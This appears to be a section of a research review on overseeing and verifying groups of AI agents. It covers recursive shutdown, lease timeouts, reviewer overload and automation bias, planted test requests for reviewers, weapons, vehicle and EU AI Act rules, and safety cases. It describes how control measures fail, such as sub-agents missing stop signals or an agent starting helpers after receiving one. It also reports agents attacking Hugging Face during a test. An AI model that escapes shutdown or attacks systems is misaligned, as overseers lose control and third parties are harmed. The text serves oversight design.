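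Maintainers may need to stop a faulty agent before they understand what went wrong. If it has delegated work, stopping it alone can leave its sub-agents running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to every agent it started.

The signal becomes less reliable with each generation. If an agent starts three others, each of these starts three more, and those do the same, there are 40 agents. Even if each signal has a 99 per cent chance of arriving, on average about one agent will keep running, because every lost signal also cuts off the agents below. An agent could also start a new helper just after passing on the signal, so the software should block new agents first.

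Time limits are a second safeguard. If each sub-agent stops unless its owner renews its permission every ten minutes, one that misses a stop signal keeps running for ten minutes at most. But if the renewal service is interrupted, healthy agents can stop too, much as Amazon's servers lost their leases during the database outage. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting how many sub-agents can run at once and how much they can consume. None of these measures lets an owner stop an agent that another company started on the owner's behalf, unless the companies agreed to this beforehand.

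Stopping the agents does not undo their work. Khan studied a related case, in which a supervising agent withdraws a plan after other agents have begun to act on it. His software records which work depends on the plan and cancels that work too. It did so in all 120 test sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan. But no software can recall an email that has already reached a customer, so owners have to decide in advance which actions must wait until a plan is final.

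### When reviewers cannot keep up

Many of these safeguards refer a decision to a person. If 100 agents each request two approvals an hour, and a careful decision takes two minutes, the owner needs seven reviewers. With only three, either the queue grows by 110 requests an hour or reviewers must cut each decision to 54 seconds.

According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers then tend to trust the agents' output without forming their own view and to approve repeated requests by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. These effects can go unnoticed for a long time because approvals continue as normal. Reid and colleagues present them as well-studied mechanisms but give no figures for how quickly they affect people who supervise groups of agents.

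Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, one person could thoroughly review about 17 runs in an eight-hour day. The experts were also unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements, even though no agents were waiting for an answer. These figures do not apply to every kind of review, since diagnosing a failure takes longer than approving a payment, but they suggest that one person can properly investigate only a small sample of what a large group of agents does.

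Owners can save reviewers' time by letting software approve low-stakes, reversible actions. If this covers 90 per cent of the 200 hourly requests, one reviewer can handle the remaining 20 in 40 minutes. The rule that sorts the requests then needs as much verification as the agents, and owners have to update it whenever the agents get a new tool. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping some decisions for people even when the software could make them, so that reviewers stay in practice.

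An owner can test whether reviewers are still effective by planting requests they should reject. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what people catch at their normal workload with what a thorough, unhurried review finds. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted requests on a quiet day but only 12 on a busy one, the owner can hire more reviewers or slow the agents down until the difference disappears.

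## What do laws and standards require, and why has the gap lasted?

Laws and standards sometimes guide or dictate how much checking owners must do. The US Defense Department has a directive on autonomous weapons, carmakers can follow the standards UL 4600 and ISO 21448, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI. All four focus on a single weapon, vehicle or product. Some require the maker to consider how it interacts with other systems, but none makes anyone responsible for showing that a group of agents from different owners is safe.

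| Rule | What it covers | Main evidence | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | One weapon system | Tests, legal review and senior officials' approval | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| ISO 21448 | One vehicle's driving functions | Analysis and tests of driving scenarios | The maker monitors vehicles in use and reassesses the risk |
| UL 4600 | One autonomous product | A safety case that an independent assessor checks | The maker updates the safety case |
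| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | One provider's AI system | Risk management, technical documents and a conformity assessment | A new assessment after a substantial modification |

### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the only one of the four to mention emergent behaviour by name. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as semi-autonomous ones. Developers must test them in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and the tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not explain how to do this analysis, and it sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee research into new verification methods and minimum thresholds for reliability, which suggests the department did not consider the existing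 ones sufficient.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. There is therefore little evidence of how strict the review was in those years.

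The rules on updates are more detailed. Engineers must check that changed software has not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states. The department's testing director can require separate tests of each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. These rules suit a weapon with a short list of modes, such as searching, tracking and firing, but would be hard to apply to a language-model agent, which has no such list.

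The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Suppose the Army and the Navy each have an approved drone that chooses its own targets, and commanders fly both over the same area. Although neither drone has changed, officials could treat one as a change in the other's surroundings, but the directive does not list other friendly autonomous systems as a reason for a new review. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a swarm of surveillance drones or to hacking agents like OpenAI's.

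Scharre (2023) compared the two versions and noticed that in the earlier one, testing and training were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked properly, whereas in the 2023 text they are meant to "provide sufficient confidence". He called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing could ensure that weapons work properly.

The directive may soon change again. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. Other recent orders favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on anti-drone equipment that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must reuse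 one another's test results, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment.

Delay can be deadly when enemy drones are attacking, and repeating an identical review would achieve little. But somebody has to decide which changes are material, and in a group that may depend on how many units there are. In the earlier example, adding the 2,000th household battery stopped the price swings from dying away, even though it was identical to the first.

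### Driverless vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise without any component failing. For example, a camera may work correctly while the software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

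The blocked warehouse corridor is a danger of this kind, because every robot in it works as its maker intended. However, the standard covers the functions of one vehicle and includes other road users only as part of the scenarios that vehicle has to handle. Nobody has to examine how vehicles from several makers affect traffic together.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. Its long lists of topics help the maker avoid omissions. The maker must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in use. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding.

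Carmakers limit what they have to show by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work, such as certain streets in daylight and dry weather. Leahy and colleagues would like to extend the idea to other autonomous systems, though they note that homes vary in different ways from roads. For a group of agents, the domain would also have to state how many other agents may be present and what they may do. Unlike the operator of an open marketplace, the owner of a warehouse could write down and enforce those limits.

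### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Suppose the warehouse owner claims that the robots will block the corridor no more than once a year. The argument might divide this into three claims: every robot follows the right-of-way rule, the rule prevents blockages between working robots, and robots rarely break down in the corridor. The evidence for these could be, respectively, an inspection of the software, a model-checking result and the maintenance log.

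An assessor can then challenge each step. For example, the model may have included only two robots, although a third can stop one of them from backing out. Setting out the argument shows where it could be wrong and which parts a change affects, but does not make it true. If the owner replaces the robots' software, the inspection is out of date, but the model-checking result may still apply.

Now the cleaning robot arrives, certified by its maker to give way in 999 of every 1,000 meetings. If it meets shelf robots 20 times a day, it will block the corridor about once every 50 days, or about seven times a year. So the owner's claim is false, even though the certificate is correct. The maker could not have known how often robots would meet in this warehouse.

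To make a claim about another company's agent, an owner therefore needs evidence of how that agent behaves under the shared system's conditions, and the owner or a trusted assessor must be able to check it. The owner also needs to know that the agent joining the system is the version its maker tested, and to hear about changes before they take effect. The companies must also agree on what terms mean. Reid and colleagues warn that "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in two companies' systems, so two agents may exchange correctly completed forms and still misunderstand each other.

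Companies that share a rulebook, an arrangement called federated governance, could write such conditions into their agreement and decide who pays if one of them breaks it. In an open environment, the owner usually cannot get this evidence. The owner can then safely claim only what holds no matter what a stranger's agent does, such as that the owner's agent cannot spend more than $500.

Safety cases also go out of date. Leahy and colleagues describe proposals for "dynamic assurance cases", which change as the system does. An autonomous system might assess how much a new situation has weakened its original verification and warn its users. A more ambitious system might run new tests and update its own verification, but engineers would then have to verify the program that does this. In a group of agents with several owners, that program would also need to detect changes in the other owners' agents.

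### The AI Act and guidance on agents

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI used for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and to AI in some regulated products. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The system must then be assessed against the Act's requirements, which most providers may do themselves. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products.

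The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and providers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from it. A company selling an agent that interviews job applicants would therefore have to consider that applicants may send their own agents. But each provider is responsible only for its own system, so even if ten providers all meet these requirements, nobody has to test the ten systems together.

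A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning and the provider described the planned change in the original assessment. The arrival of another company's agent does not modify the provider's system, so it would not normally require a new assessment. The provider might still notice the effects, because it has to monitor the system after sale. The high-risk duties probably would not apply to many of the agents in earlier examples, such as those that book travel or buy parts.

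Work specifically on AI agents is newer and mostly voluntary. In early 2026 the US standards institute NIST began an initiative on agent standards, focusing on security, identity and agents' ability to work together. Reliable identities would help an owner confirm which agent it was dealing with, but not predict how a group of agents would behave. Reid and colleagues list several other 2026 publications as guidance on governing single agents, including a framework from Singapore and advice from Australia's signals directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They also cite AIUC-1, an AI agent standard that requires logs of the whole chain of actions. These logs help after a failure but don't establish beforehand that a group of agents is safe.

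Aviation has rules that cover a whole system of interacting parts. Reid and colleagues note that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Companies whose agents interact on the internet have no comparable body.

### What an assessor can sign

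Inside a company, a risk assessor often decides whether to release an agent, and conventionally needs a full list of what the system may do. Suppose a travel-booking agent has five possible actions (search, ask the traveller, request approval, pay and cancel) and can take up to four steps. There are 780 possible sequences, which software can list and check instantly. With 20 actions and up to ten steps, there are more than 10 trillion. If one of the actions is to use a web browser, a full list is impossible, because any website can offer new actions.

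This is why many agents stall at the approval stage unless companies narrow what they can do. Consultations that Reid and colleagues held in mid-2026 showed that the agents approved for use inside companies mostly do work that staff can review or software can check, such as writing code. Agents that deal with customers have strict limits. They might extract information from documents, or answer questions from a handbook and refuse those it doesn't cover. Some of these systems have several agents, but one passes the entire request to the next, and often only one is active at a time.

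Such a design avoids many of the failures of groups because its agents interact very little. The report on these consultations does not include how many agents assessors rejected or how many of those would have caused harm, so it cannot show whether the caution is excessive.

An assessor does not always need a complete list of what the agent might do. If the assessor knows that the payment software rejects anything above $500, they can accept that limit without listing what the agent might buy. But this approach covers only the harms somebody thought to limit. The agent could stay under $500 and still send the traveller's medical details to a hotel.

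### Do deployers already hold back?

If companies release only what they can check, methods may lag behind what agents could do but not far behind what they are allowed to do. The best evidence for this is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and others, December 2025), which draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68 per cent of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it largely by keeping their agents simple.

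Companies show similar restraint in using agents to trade with each other. According to Reid and colleagues, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates, but the other side is still largely human in both cases. The federated market in which purchasing agents bargain with sales agents is therefore mostly a forecast.

This evidence is limited because Pan and others' survey predates the models of 2026, and practitioners who answer surveys about agents may not be typical. Human evaluation works only while there are few enough runs for people to read. Even with a limit of ten steps per agent, a hundred agents could take a thousand steps in total before anyone intervened.

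Restraint is also voluntary, and some users show little. A person who installs OpenClaw at home needs no approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have started to act as customers of companies' services, so a carefully restricted agent can end up dealing with an unrestricted one. In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which no check before release would have covered.

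Outsiders can rarely confirm how thoroughly developers have checked their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so these figures measure only what they disclosed.

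### Explaining the lag

No algorithm can check every open system, and Leahy and colleagues add that designers cannot model aspects of the surroundings they do not know exist. These limits only rule out a method that always works. They do not explain why simple faults persist, such as the race condition in Amazon's address records, which a small model could have exposed.

Cost explains more of the gap, but mainly why nobody can demonstrate very high reliability. Showing a failure rate of one in a million would cost thousands of times more than a few hundred runs of a large group of agents, and each change to the group could mean paying again. A company that trains such models can easily afford a few hundred runs, so cost doesn't explain well why developers run so few group tests when they release models.

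The gap has lasted partly because companies can gain by releasing systems early. Suppose a group of agents has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident, and further testing would reduce this to 2 per cent. The testing would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile overall if the delay costs the company $3 million. But if half the harm would fall on other people, testing saves the company only $2 million, and the company does better to release at once. Making the company liable for the whole accident would reverse that choice, provided investigators could establish whose agent caused it.

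Incentives can also encourage caution. Reid and colleagues found that companies restricted their customer-facing agents because of reputational risk and, in sectors such as finance, regulation. Commercial pressure also cannot explain how the problem began, because when Hinchey and colleagues complained about it in 2001, they were writing about spacecraft for a cautious public agency that controlled every part of its missions.

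NASA owned the whole system in the same example, and Amazon and OpenAI owned theirs when those systems failed. These cases are evidence against explaining the gap by the lack of a single owner. That lack matters much more when agents from different companies interact, because nobody has the authority to run a joint evaluation and each rule in the table covers only one maker's product.

A lack of methods seems to be the most persistent cause, since specialists have reported it throughout the period and rule-makers have had the same difficulty. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Standards for testing groups of agents are hard to write without methods that have a record of predicting failures. Building that record requires data on failures, most of which companies hold and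 have reasons not to publish.

Better methods would still need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in the systems' operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring.

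Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon owns these systems and wrote the guidelines, so a lack of ownership or rules can't explain the uncertainty. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.
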